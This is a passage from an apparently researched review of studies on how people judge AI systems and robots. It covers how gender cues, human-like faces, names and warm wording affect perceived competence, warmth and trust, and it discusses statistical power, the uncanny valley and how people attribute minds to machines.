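Players were randomly assigned a face, but not the gender they would see in it. A player who already liked the manager may have rated it more highly on everything that sounded pleasant, perhaps including femininity, rather than liking it because it looked feminine. This was possible because players rated the manager's femininity and masculinity after the award, just before they rated its competence. Comparing players by the face they were assigned would have avoided this problem, although any real effect would have looked weaker because players disagreed about the faces' gender.

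The female faces were also rated more competent than the male ones before the game. The high-competence female face scored 6.61 and the male one 6.18, and the gap was wider for the low-competence faces, at 5.74 and 4.28. Players with a feminine manager were therefore more likely to see a face that other people had already judged more competent. The higher ratings might reflect a stereotype in women's favour, or they might be an accident of a few pictures. The low-competence faces were blurrier, for instance, probably because people agree less about what an incompetent person looks like.

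The two experiments are hard to compare because they differed in more than the presence of a face. Players in the first read how the manager dealt with problems, while players in the second had to guess its ability from a slightly blurred portrait. Competence may have mattered less in the second experiment because players could learn little about it from a portrait, not because the face distracted them. A cleaner test would give everyone the same description and show a face to only half of them.

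The questions about competence also differed. Participants in the text experiment judged how competent the manager's evaluation had been, while those in the face experiment judged how competent the manager "appears", which invites people to judge by looks. The questions about trust were almost identical, so this objection does not apply to the result on trust. But the effect on trust was only 0.006, and the text experiment had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. Gender may therefore have had a similar small effect on trust in both experiments, but one that reached statistical significance in only one of them.

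Before the game, all players had also rated an experienced male manager and an experienced female manager on the same six questions. This may have made them think about gender, and people who don't want to seem sexist might then be generous to a female-looking manager. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study with the same game, by an overlapping team, that pointed in the opposite direction. In that study, Cui and Yasseri found that people judged female AI managers more harshly than male ones after an unfavourable decision.

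The face experiment is still good evidence against a large penalty for AI managers that look like women, because a sample of 1,348 people would very probably have revealed one. It is much weaker evidence that faces create a bias in women's favour.

### Faces with few signs of gender

Weak cues could explain why the pronouns had no effect, and the same may be true of some pictures. Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026), in *The design of neutrality*, recruited 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people, and told them they were giving feedback on a prototype virtual assistant. Each person saw nine computer-generated faces. According to ratings in an earlier study, three looked feminine, three masculine and three neutral. Participants rated how well each avatar could, for example, lead or stand its ground (agency) and show empathy or kindness (communion). They also rated its likeability and attractiveness,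 and how much they would like to interact with it.

The avatar's gender alone had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. Reina and colleagues suggest the cues were too subtle. The pictures stopped at the forehead, so the avatars had no hair, and they had no make-up, clothes, body or voice. The robot heads in Eyssel and Hegel's experiment, which did prompt stereotypes, differed mainly in their hair.

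Using three faces for each gender makes the result less likely to depend on one odd picture. However, the analysis also had to allow for differences between individual faces. With so few faces per gender, these differences could hide a modest effect of gender, and recruiting more participants would not solve the problem.

Weak cues do not explain all of these results. In the job-interview study by Lau and colleagues, the avatars were photorealistic and professionally dressed. All four had the same voice settings, so the gender cues were only visual, but about 95% of participants identified the avatars' gender and race as the researchers intended. The interviewer's gender had no detectable effect on participants' trust, their comfort with being assessed by AI or their willingness to have another AI interview.

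Before they learned the result, participants who had met a Black interviewer trusted its ability slightly more than those who had met a White one (5.64 against 5.28 out of 7), the opposite of what a negative stereotype would predict. They were also more willing to be interviewed by AI again (4.07 against 3.70 out of 5). Lau and colleagues did not design the experiment to find out why. Some participants may have been careful not to seem prejudiced. Almost half of the participants were Black, and some of them may have been pleased to meet a Black interviewer. There was only one avatar for each combination of race and gender, so people may also have preferred particular faces.

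### The machine's task

A job can tell people more about a machine than its appearance does. Neuteboom and de Graaf (2021), in *People's Perceptions of Gendered Robots Performing Gender Stereotypical Tasks*, showed 89 people a picture of Pepper, a humanoid robot. It wore either a blue tie and had the name Alexander, or a pink scarf and the name Alexandra. Participants read that it worked in a hospital, where it either analysed medical data to suggest treatments or listened to patients and gave them emotional support. They rated its competence on a seven-point scale, with these averages:

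| | Analysing medical data | Giving emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| **Alexander** | 4.41 | 4.04 |
| **Alexandra** | 4.46 | 3.63 |

The task had a medium effect on perceived competence (*d* = 0.58), but the robot's gender had no detectable effect (*d* = 0.17). The pattern was similar for trust in the robot's ability (*d* = 0.47 for the task and 0.25 for gender). Neuteboom and de Graaf think that people generally see robots as tools for practical jobs. If so, people may doubt that a robot of either gender can comfort a patient.

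The gender cues were not very convincing, however. In a pre-test, 12 people rated the robots on a nine-point scale from mostly male to mostly female. Alexandra averaged 7.67 and Alexander 5.56, which is slightly on the female side of the midpoint. The experiment therefore compared a clearly feminine robot with a slightly feminine one. With about 45 people for each robot, it could also easily have missed a small effect. The task mattered more than the scarf or tie in this experiment, but the results might have been different with a robot that people saw as male.

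As with robot guards, the task may determine which gender has the advantage. Han and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars in which the usual effect of gender reversed, because people associate caution with women and value it in a driver. Reina and colleagues describe a simulated shop experiment in which people judged male robots more severely than female ones for making errors. Choosing the winner of a game might also call for qualities, such as fairness, that people associate with women. That could help explain why players preferred feminine-looking managers, but Han and colleagues could not test this because all the managers had the same job.

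### Differences between the people judging

If women preferred female avatars and men preferred male ones to the same degree, the two kinds of avatar would get the same average score. Reina and colleagues looked for this pattern and found no sign of it. Non-binary participants did not prefer the neutral faces either, and they rated all the avatars lower than men and women did. On the seven-point scale for willingness to interact, they averaged 2.77, compared with 4.20 for women and 4.52 for men.

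Participants had also answered questions about hostile and patronising attitudes towards women, and similar attitudes towards men. Non-binary participants scored lower on all these measures of prejudice. When Reina and colleagues took the scores into account, they could no longer detect a difference between the groups in ratings of agency, communion or likeability. The differences in attractiveness and willingness to interact shrank but remained. The researchers suggest that non-binary participants may have been rejecting traditional ideas about gender, including the idea of a scale from "masculine" to "feminine".

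Reina and colleagues also raise the possibility that some participants tended to agree with whatever the questionnaire said, which would raise both their prejudice scores and their avatar ratings without one causing the other. This fits well with the finding that people who were more hostile towards men gave higher ratings to avatars in general, not only to feminine ones. Participants also answered the questions about prejudice last, after seeing nine faces, when the topic of the study was fairly easy to guess. The evidence that prejudice changes how people respond to an avatar's gender is weaker still. A few results depended on the combination of hostile sexism, the avatar's gender and the participant's gender, but they were barely significant and did not show that sexist participants simply rated feminine avatars lower.

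In the job-interview study, the match between participant and avatar mattered more than the avatar's gender. Press coverage has confused the direction of this result. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews*, first writes that the participants who most resembled their interviewer were more likely to feel unfairly treated. Further down, the same article reports that those who matched it in both race and gender were less likely to feel this. The averages in the paper by Lau and colleagues support the second version:

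| What participant and avatar shared | Fairness of the outcome (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Race and gender | 2.92 |
| Neither | 2.90 |
| Gender only | 2.64 |
| Race only | 2.62 |

Greater resemblance therefore did not steadily raise or lower the sense of unfairness. The gaps are also small, at about 0.3 standard deviations. Nordqvist adds that participants' trust declined after the rejection, but the researchers measured trust only before it. Their finding that trust was high with every avatar applies to people who did not yet know they had been rejected.

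The effect of race on perceived bias was also modest. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether their ethnicity had affected how the AI treated them. They averaged 2.19 when the interviewer was of another race and 1.82 when it was of their own, both on the "disagree" side of the scale. This question measured whether participants thought the avatar was prejudiced, which is separate from whether they stereotyped it, because a person can suspect an interviewer of bias and still think it competent.

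### Whether stereotypes have changed

People may also have become less likely to think men are more competent than women. If so, recent experiments should find weaker effects than older ones, even with identical robots. The existing studies are a poor test of this, because an experiment with German students in 2012 and one with British or American online recruits in 2026 differ in participants, pictures and questions as well as date.

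It would help to ask the same participants about women and men as well as machines. Han and colleagues had players rate the experienced male and female managers before the game, but their paper does not report how the ratings compared. Without that comparison, the result for feminine faces could mean either that players did not believe men make more competent managers, or that they believed it about people but did not apply it to an AI.

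A general decline in stereotypes cannot be the whole explanation, because Grassini and colleagues still found a stereotype about suitable tasks in 2026.

### How small samples produce disagreement

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant result if an effect of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a comparison of two equal groups, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

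$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. A *d* of 0.2 gives about 392 people per group, and a more exact calculation gives 394. The same exact method gives the smallest difference that groups of other sizes can detect with 80% power:

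| People per group | Smallest *d* with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.74 |
| 45 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.50 |
| 157 | 0.32 |
| 394 | 0.20 |

The first row applies to an experiment in which 60 people each judge one of two robots. Its difference of 0.74 is nearly twice the 0.4 that Grassini and colleagues found between masculine and feminine robots on masculine tasks, in a study with about 157 people per robot. The second row roughly matches Neuteboom and de Graaf's experiment, where the estimated effects of gender on competence and on trust in the robot's ability were between 0.17 and 0.25.

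Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. Suppose the true difference is 0.2 and many teams each test 30 people per group. Only about 12% will get a significant result, because the difference in their sample must be at least 0.52, more than two and a half times the true one. Most teams would report no stereotype and a few would report a fairly strong one, although all of them studied the same weak effect. If journals prefer to publish significant results, readers will mostly see the exaggerated ones.

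This could explain much of the disagreement between small studies, but it does not explain well the feminine advantage that Han and colleagues found with 1,348 people. Their comparison is hard to interpret because the faces differed in competence and players decided for themselves which gender they were looking at, and a larger sample does not correct for either problem.

### Whether people saw the intended gender

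Researchers can check whether a gender cue worked by asking participants if the machine seemed male, female or neither. If they don't, a finding of no effect is ambiguous. Participants may have seen the robot as female and not stereotyped it, or they may never have seen it as female.

Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender*, reviewed research from 2014 to 2024 and reported that a third of studies manipulated an agent's gender without measuring how people perceived it. The exact count was 54 of the 191 papers they assessed in full, or 28%. That percentage understates the problem, because 60 of the 191 papers were not about agent gender. The review includes 43 studies that both manipulated gender and measured how people perceived it, so more than half of the studies that manipulated gender did not measure perceptions of it.

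Designers and researchers can easily misjudge what gender people will see in a robot. Seaborn and colleagues note that people may see the robot Pepper as a boy in Japan and as a woman in the West. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022) lists an experiment in which participants thought a robot with no gender cues was more male than the one designed to be male. In another, people saw no significant difference in gender between a robot face designed to be male and a neutral one. If people see a robot with no gender cues as male, comparing a "male" robot with a "neutral" one may amount to comparing two male robots.

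### The balance of evidence on robots

Perugia and Lisy reviewed 35 papers on humanoid robots, published between 2005 and 2021, with 3,902 participants in total. They included only experiments that used the same model of robot for each gender, so that differences in size or build would not distort the comparison. They concluded that a robot's gender has its strongest effect on stereotyping and does not affect how much people like or accept the robot.

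These two findings are compatible. Many of the apparent contradictions between studies may arise because some teams asked which jobs suit a robot and others asked for an overall opinion of it.

The conclusion about liking and acceptance is less secure than the one about stereotyping. The typical experiment in the review had about 80 participants and the largest had 421, so none had the 788 needed to detect a *d* of 0.2 between two separate groups. Some experiments needed fewer participants because each person judged several robots, but many could still have been too small to detect a small effect on liking. At least 12 of the 35 papers also did not check which gender participants perceived the robots to have. Perugia and Lisy did not combine the results into an average effect, so the review does not show how large the effect on stereotypes is.

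Neither the review nor the larger experiments since then support a general belief that male-looking machines are more competent. Grassini and colleagues found an advantage for the masculine robot only on masculine tasks. Reina and colleagues found no effect of gender on agency, and Han and colleagues found a very small competence advantage for feminine faces. If most people strongly associated a male appearance with competence in machines, all three studies should have found that effect.

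## Does a more human-like AI seem warmer and more competent?

Making an AI more human-like usually makes it seem warmer, but less often makes it seem more competent. The effect depends on which human-like feature designers add. Friendly wording has raised warmth ratings in most experiments, while faces and bodies have had mixed results. This section compares machines by how closely they resemble people, regardless of the kind of person they resemble. For the bank's mortgage assistant, that would mean comparing an orb, a cartoon adviser and a lifelike adviser.

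### Faces and bodies

In *Human or AI Customer Service*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of avatar for a customer service chatbot: a human, a caricature of a human, an animal and a functional design. Participants' first impressions of the chatbot were warmer, more competent and more trustworthy when it had a human or caricatured avatar, and eye tracking showed that they looked at those two avatars more often and for longer. The researchers recommend caricatures, which improve first impressions without using a real person's photo and with less risk of looking eerie or raising false hopes.

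However, the more human the avatar looked, the more likely participants were to think that a human was answering them. Some of them may therefore have been rating the warmth and competence of what they thought was a human employee. A bank that tells its customers they are talking to an AI might not get the same benefit.

In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag (2025) tested how realistic a human avatar should be. In Germany, 491 people each watched a one-minute video in which an AI-generated presenter explained research on gene therapy for colour blindness. The presenter was a man or a woman, and either fairly realistic or cartoonish. Participants rated the presenter's expertise (close to competence), benevolence (close to warmth) and integrity (honesty and fairness).

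The realistic presenters scored higher than the cartoonish ones on all three ratings, although the researchers had expected people to trust the cartoonish ones more. The effect was largest for benevolence (partial eta squared of 0.041), followed by integrity (0.026) and expertise (0.011). Realism therefore raised perceived warmth more than perceived competence, although all three effects were fairly small.

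Male presenters also scored higher on expertise (0.019), but not on the other two ratings. Several larger experiments failed to find this stereotype, and the scientific topic may have helped to trigger it here. The cartoonish woman had the lowest average for expertise, at 3.44 out of 5, and the cartoonish man had the highest, at 3.91. There was only one video of each kind, so the cartoonish woman's video may have been worse than the others. If so, it would also have lowered the average for cartoonish presenters and exaggerated the benefit of realism.

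Bodies had a similar effect in an experiment with real robots. Mandl, Brade and colleagues (2023), in *Social Perception of Embodied Digital Technologies Interacting With Humans*, showed 293 people short videos in which a person met a machine where two corridors crossed and let it go first. The machines included two humanoid robots, Pepper and the smaller Nao, and a six-legged robot. Pepper and Nao both scored 0.8 points higher than the six-legged robot on a five-point scale that combined sociability and morality. Pepper also seemed more competent than the other two robots, but Nao seemed no more competent than the six-legged one, perhaps because Nao looks like a toy. Participants found all the machines about equally trustworthy.

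In earlier studies by some of the same researchers, people who saw still pictures judged industrial robots to be more competent than humanoid ones such as Pepper. Mandl and colleagues suggest that the setting explains the difference. The pictures showed the industrial robot in a clear job, whereas the videos showed a social encounter in which Pepper waved. A human shape may make a robot seem more competent at dealing with people and less competent at factory work.

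Participants in the video experiment could also answer that a word did not fit robots. Pepper's average for sociability and morality came from only 92 of the 293 people, compared with 271 for competence. This is partly because competence was measured with one question, and sociability and morality with several. But many people apparently doubt that a robot can be kind or honest, and they would have had to choose a number if the questionnaire had not included that option.

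### Names, first-person text and imagined robots

In *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Perceived Warmth and Competence of Artificial Intelligence*, Cui, Qiao and Liu (2026) report six experiments in China on whether people are more willing to work with an AI when it is more human-like. They proposed that human-likeness increases willingness by making the AI seem warmer and more competent.

In the first two experiments, participants read about an AI that would join their team. For half, it introduced itself in the first person as "Archie". The rest read an impersonal description of a system with an acronym for a name. In the next three experiments, participants imagined a robot that was either very human-like or barely human-like. In two of these, they also named and described the robot, then read a news article about robots before giving their ratings. In the last experiment, participants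 saw pictures of real robots. The table shows the average rating for the human-like version minus the average for the machine-like one, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Warmth | Competence | Willingness to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, AI that evaluates staff | 278 | +0.49 | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Text, AI that helps with tasks | 180 | +0.70 | Not detectable | Not detectable |
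| Imagined robot | 136 | +1.29 (both ratings combined) | See warmth | +0.85 |
| Imagined and described robot, followed by reassuring news | 178 | +2.05 | +0.61 | +0.69 |
| Imagined and described robot, followed by alarming news | 178 | +1.86 | +0.59 | +0.59 |
| Pictures of robots | 178 | Not detectable | Not detectable | −0.40 |

A name and first-person text made the AI seem warmer but no more competent. One reason may be that competence ratings had little room to rise, since both versions scored about 6 out of 7 in the second experiment.

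The much larger effects for imagined robots are less informative than they look. In the two experiments where people described their robot, the instructions for the human-like one suggested empathy, humour and flexible responses to surprises. The instructions for the machine-like one suggested no personality or emotions and strict obedience to commands. People who described the human-like robot then rated it as warm and capable, which is close to what the researchers had told them to imagine. These experiments show what qualities people associate with a human-like robot, but a real product might not have them.

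To test the proposed path, Cui and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cue into a part that passes through another judgement, such as warmth, and a part that does not:

$$\text{total effect} = a \times b + c'$$

Here *a* is how much the cue raises warmth, *b* is how much people's willingness to cooperate rises with each extra point of warmth, among those who saw the same version, and *c'* is the cue's remaining effect on willingness. In the first experiment, the name and first-person text raised warmth by 0.49 points, and each point of warmth was associated with about 0.45 points more willingness. Multiplying these gives 0.22. The remaining effect was −0.11, so the total was about 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. In the experiment where people described a robot and then read reassuring news, the effect through warmth was 0.38 points and the effect through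 competence was 0.28, and almost no effect remained.

The weak point is *b*, because the researchers did not decide who found the AI warm. People who like AI in general may rate it as warm and also be willing to work with it. In the first two experiments, participants also said whether they would work with the AI before they rated its warmth, so some may have rated it as warm because they had just said they would.

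The study used the news articles to test whether people who feel threatened by robots would respond differently. An alarming article about jobs and safety made people feel more threatened than a reassuring one, but it did not change the effect of human-likeness.

Pictures had a different effect from words. More human-like robots seemed neither warmer nor more competent, and people were slightly less willing to work with them (4.70 against 5.10). This difference in willingness was of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.052, or 0.039 after adjusting for participants' gender). It occurred among people who worried that robots blur the line between humans and machines. People who worried little about this were equally willing to work with either kind of robot.

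When the researchers instead compared participants by how human they felt the robot was, those who saw it as more human also found it warmer and more competent, and were more willing to work with it. Cui and colleagues conclude that perceiving a robot as human-like helps cooperation, but physical resemblance does not. The distinction is useful, but this comparison has the same problem as grouping AI managers by the gender that players saw in them, because participants who already liked a robot may have seen it as more human for that reason.

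### Warmth can also make a machine seem human

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, studied the reverse effect by varying a chatbot's warmth and competence and measuring how human it seemed. The chatbot used only text and ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. Hidden instructions set its warmth and competence each to a minimal, medium or maximal level.

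The instructions varied warmth and competence for 58 of the 115 participants, and two kinds of empathy for the other 57: affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings) and cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels). Each person had 18 interactions with the chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The table shows how much average ratings, on seven-point scales, rose from the minimal to the maximal level.

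| Quality the researchers varied | How human it seemed | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Competence | Not detectable | 2.31 | 3.02 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Warmth is therefore both a cause and a result of seeming human. Archie's name and first-person text made an AI seem warmer, and in this study warmer replies made a chatbot seem more human. If a survey finds only that people who think a chatbot is human-like also think it is warm, it cannot show which judgement came first. Customers may still treat a bank's assistant as a person if the bank replaces its face with an orb but keeps its chatty, caring tone.

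Trust depended mainly on competence. This was partly a sensible reaction to bad answers, because the minimal level made the chatbot less capable and coherent. Most of the gain in trust came between the minimal and medium levels, and the step from medium to maximal added only 0.34 points.

Participants rated the most competent version 0.86 points warmer than the least competent one, and the warmest version 0.40 points more competent than the coldest. This differs from the trade-off between warmth and competence that Fiske and colleagues described for some human groups. People who have just talked to a chatbot have direct evidence of its ability, so they may rely less on stereotypes.

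The result for cognitive empathy is harder to interpret, because instructing the chatbot to show more of it raised participants' ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points but their ratings of its competence by 0.80. They may have trusted this chatbot more because it gave better answers, rather than because it seemed to understand them.

Kadambi and colleagues also write that a friendly but incompetent chatbot seemed less human, but their analysis does not support this. The effect of warmth on how human the chatbot seemed did not depend detectably on its competence (*p* = 0.154).

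### The uncanny valley

The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like a machine more as it becomes more human-like, until it looks almost human. At that point they find it eerie and like it much less. Their liking recovers as the machine becomes indistinguishable from a healthy person. On a graph, the drop and recovery look like a valley, hence the name "uncanny valley". Mori placed corpses in the valley and suggested that movement makes it deeper. The curve was a conjecture and did not come from measurements.

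A test of the curve needs many levels of human-likeness, because an experiment with two levels can only show that one is higher than the other. Researchers often fit a cubic equation, where *h* is human-likeness:

$$\text{liking} = b_0 + b_1h + b_2h^2 + b_3h^3$$

The cubed term allows the line to rise, fall and rise again. If adding the squared and cubed terms does not improve the fit, there is no evidence of a valley in the data.

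In 2016 Maya Mathur and David Reichling found an uncanny valley in people's ratings of 80 real robots' faces. It also affected how far people trusted the robots in an investment game. But *Conformity, Comfortability, and Chatbots* (Reitter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, found no valley for chatbots. In a first experiment, 83 people rated how human-like 50 avatars were. Other participants then talked to a chatbot with one of these avatars and rated how likeable it was. The avatar's human-likeness had no detectable effect on likeability, which was most closely related to what the chatbot wrote.

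Both results may be right, because a face matters a great deal when it is all people have to judge, and less when it is a still picture beside a conversation. The avatars in the thesis didn't move, and Mori expected movement to make the effect stronger.

Researchers disagree about why almost-human figures unsettle people. Mori thought the feeling might protect people from dangers such as dead bodies. Others attribute it to the difficulty of deciding whether a figure is human. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner attribute it to the impression that a machine can feel. Another explanation is perceptual mismatch, in which some of a figure's features lead people to expect a human and others do not fit that expectation. A face might have realistic skin but glassy eyes, or a natural smile that is out of time with the voice.

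If mismatch is the cause, no particular degree of human-likeness is eerie in itself. A cartoon with simple skin, eyes and movements should not seem eerie because its features are consistent, but a lifelike face with one unconvincing feature should. Jari Kätsyri and colleagues reviewed the research in 2015 and found support for this explanation. A year later, Karl MacDorman and Debaleena Chattopadhyay reported that inconsistent levels of realism made faces seem eerier, but uncertainty about what a figure was did not.

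Baake and colleagues present their result as evidence against the uncanny valley, since people trusted the more realistic presenters more. But participants rated these presenters' realism at only 2.90 on average, on a scale where 1 meant, for example, "computer-animated" and 5 meant "real". The cartoonish presenters averaged 2.07. The researchers acknowledge that both kinds may have been on the first slope of Mori's curve, where more realism should increase liking. They also measured trustworthiness rather than eeriness, and a viewer can find a presenter creepy but still believe what it says about gene therapy.

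*Less Artificial, More Intelligent* comes closer to testing the far side of the valley, with four experiments on very realistic "digital humans" for customer service. People liked the commercial ones better than chatbots but otherwise judged the two much the same. A human secretly controlled others, while participants believed an AI did. Participants still preferred a real person on a video call, but the researchers found no difference once they allowed for picture quality. This fits both Mori's curve and the mismatch explanation, because a figure that looks and communicates like a human has no mismatch to notice. However, the tasks were simple, and harder ones might have revealed a difference.

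### The expectation gap

A human-like cue may also lead people to expect more ability than the system has, a mismatch called the expectation gap. A customer who sees a senior banker's face beside the mortgage assistant may expect expert advice and be more annoyed by a mistake than if they had seen an orb.

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) compares two competing theories. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so high expectations improve their opinion of a system. According to contrast theory, people compare a system with what they expected, so high expectations make the same performance look worse.

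In the first of three experiments, 140 people planned a trip with what they thought was an AI. In fact, trained workers typed the replies without knowing what each participant had read about the system. Some participants read that it was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", which both suggest competence. Others read that it was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and a control group read no description. These were the average ratings on five-point scales:

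| | Description suggests low competence | Description suggests high competence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

After using the AI, people preferred the one described as less competent, as contrast theory predicts. Descriptions that suggested warmth did not have this drawback. They made people more willing to cooperate with the AI (4.23 against 3.85), and people talked to it for longer. But in another experiment, 80 people who had only read a description were much keener to try a system that sounded competent (2.95 against 1.50). Promising competence may therefore attract users but make them harder to keep.

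Khadpe and colleagues warn that designers who promise competence set their systems up for failure, but their first experiment did not really test failure, because even people who expected a competent system rated it above their expectations, though by a smaller margin than people who expected less. In the remaining experiment, with about 20 people for each of five descriptions, only the "toddler" stood out. Willingness to keep using the system averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student" and 3.35 for a "trained professional", and the last two did not differ detectably. A bank is unlikely to describe its mortgage assistant as a toddler, and a more plausible modest description may gain it very little.

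*When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence that human-like chatbots can disappoint people, using data from an international telecommunications company and four experiments. A human-like chatbot left angry customers less satisfied, lowered their opinion of the company and made them less likely to buy from it again. It did not have these effects on customers who were not angry. The researchers argue that human-like features raise people's expectations of what the chatbot can do, and that angry people respond more harshly when it falls short. They advise companies to play down the abilities of a human-like chatbot.

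Both studies date from when customer service chatbots were much less capable, so their results may not apply to current ones. More recently, Hu, Acikgoz and Yu (2026), in *The Physical, Emotional, and Autonomous Anthropomorphism of Service Chatbots*, separated physical cues, emotional cues and signs that a chatbot can act on its own. Signs of autonomy made a chatbot seem more competent, which made customers more satisfied. Emotional cues made it seem warmer but did not increase satisfaction with practical services, and physical cues had no significant effect on satisfaction.

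In two further experiments, Hu and colleagues found that signs of autonomy raised perceived competence less when the chatbot was also very emotional. This conflicts with Kadambi and colleagues' result, in which a warm chatbot seemed slightly more competent. The purpose of the conversation may explain the difference, since someone who wants a refund may see sympathy as a delay.

*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated an older experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human style, and mostly found smaller effects. The style still gave people a stronger sense that someone was there, which improved their opinion of the brand, but it had no significant overall effect on warmth or competence. Perhaps people now expect any chatbot to write this way, much as Heyselaar suggested that people stopped being polite to desktop computers once they became ordinary. If a human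 style no longer stands out, it may also raise expectations less, but neither of these newer studies shows whether a face still makes a chatbot's mistakes more damaging.

### Which cues changed which judgement

In this table, "no clear effect" means that the researchers did not detect one.

| Cue | Warmth | Competence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or caricatured avatar, compared with an animal or functional one | Higher | Higher | Cao and colleagues |
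| More realistic video presenter | Higher | Slightly higher | Baake and colleagues |
| Humanoid robot on video, compared with a six-legged one | Higher | Higher for Pepper, no clear effect for Nao | Mandl and colleagues |
| More human-like robot in pictures | No clear effect | No clear effect | Cui and colleagues |
| Human name and first-person text | Higher | No clear effect | Cui and colleagues |
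| Conversational writing style | No clear overall effect | No clear overall effect | *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* |
| Warmer replies | Higher | Slightly higher | Kadambi and colleagues |
| More competent replies | Higher | Higher | Kadambi and colleagues |
| Emotional cues in customer service | Higher | Weakened the benefit of autonomy | Hu and colleagues |
| Description that suggests competence | No clear effect | Higher expected usability, lower usability after use | Khadpe and colleagues |
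| Description that suggests warmth | Higher before use, no clear effect after | No clear effect | Khadpe and colleagues |

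## How does a human-like design lead people to see a mind in a machine?

Attributing a mind to a machine goes further than judging it warm or competent. A customer can find a bank's AI mortgage assistant both warm and competent and still believe it has no mind. People readily credit chatbots with mental agency, the capacity to think and act, but are much more hesitant to credit them with experience, the capacity to feel. A face or a few sentences about the machine's own feelings can shift their judgement.

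### Thinking and feeling

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested psychologists' earlier assumption that people see things as differing only in how much mind they have. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 online surveys. In each survey, a person compared every pair of 13 characters on one question, such as which was more able to feel pain. The characters included adults, a baby, a dog, a frog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet.

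The researchers asked about 18 mental capacities and looked for those whose ratings rose and fell together from one character to the next. They found two groups. Experience covered 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, joy, rage and consciousness. Agency covered the other seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Roughly, people place a few familiar characters like this:

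| | Capacity to think and act | Capacity to feel |
|---|---|---|
| **Adult** | High | High |
| **Baby** | Low | High |
| **Robot** | Moderate | Low |
| **God** | High | Low |

Theriault and Young (2014) explain that people may think a robot can form complex goals but doubt that it can feel pain or fear. They easily accept that a baby has sensations, while recognising that it cannot plan much.

Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for only 8%. The best reason to keep both dimensions, rather than use a single scale from less mind to more mind, is that they predict different moral judgements. When people chose which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, their choices correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. When they chose which one they would find more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 with agency and 0.85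 with experience.

The same division appears when people judge a single AI system. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states from 1 to 100. The average rating was 59 for states related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and 12 for states related to experience, such as happiness and fear.

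Mental agency and experience resemble competence and warmth but are not the same. A warehouse robot that plans its own route but drops the boxes shows agency but little competence. Experience and warmth differ more. Rage counts as experience, but an enraged person doesn't seem warm. Recognising emotions counts as agency, so an assistant that notices a customer's worry and replies kindly could seem friendly and perceptive without seeming to feel any concern.

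### Whether machines disturb people by seeming to feel

*Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012) proposes an explanation for the uncanny valley, the drop in liking for almost-human figures. It suggests that people expect machines to act but not to feel, so a lifelike face disturbs them because it leads them to see a mind that can feel.

In the first experiment, 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a 12-second video of a lifelike robot called Kaspar. Some saw its face, and others saw it from behind, with only the wiring visible. In the second, 45 people read about a supercomputer described as merely powerful, able to plan ahead with self-control, or able to feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". In the third, 44 people saw a picture of a man described as normal, unable to plan or unable to feel. Everyone rated on five-point scales how uneasy, unnerved and "creeped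 out" they felt.

| What people saw or read about | Average unease (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Kaspar from behind | 1.32 |
| Kaspar's face | 1.77 |
| Ordinary supercomputer | 1.22 |
| Supercomputer that plans | 1.36 |
| Supercomputer that feels | 3.27 |
| Ordinary man | 1.88 |
| Man who cannot plan | 1.98 |
| Man who cannot feel | 2.88 |

People who saw Kaspar's face also rated it more able to feel (1.71 against 1.30), but did not rate it higher on agency (1.87 against 2.00). All these ratings are close to 1, which meant "not at all", so few people can have thought Kaspar felt anything. The written description of a feeling computer had a far larger effect than the face. Gray and Wegner conclude that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and that breaking either expectation disturbs them.

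However, the second experiment has two weaknesses. A hungry, frightened supercomputer is odder and more threatening than one with self-control, and people might have minded less if the computer had felt joy. Also, only about 15 people read each description.

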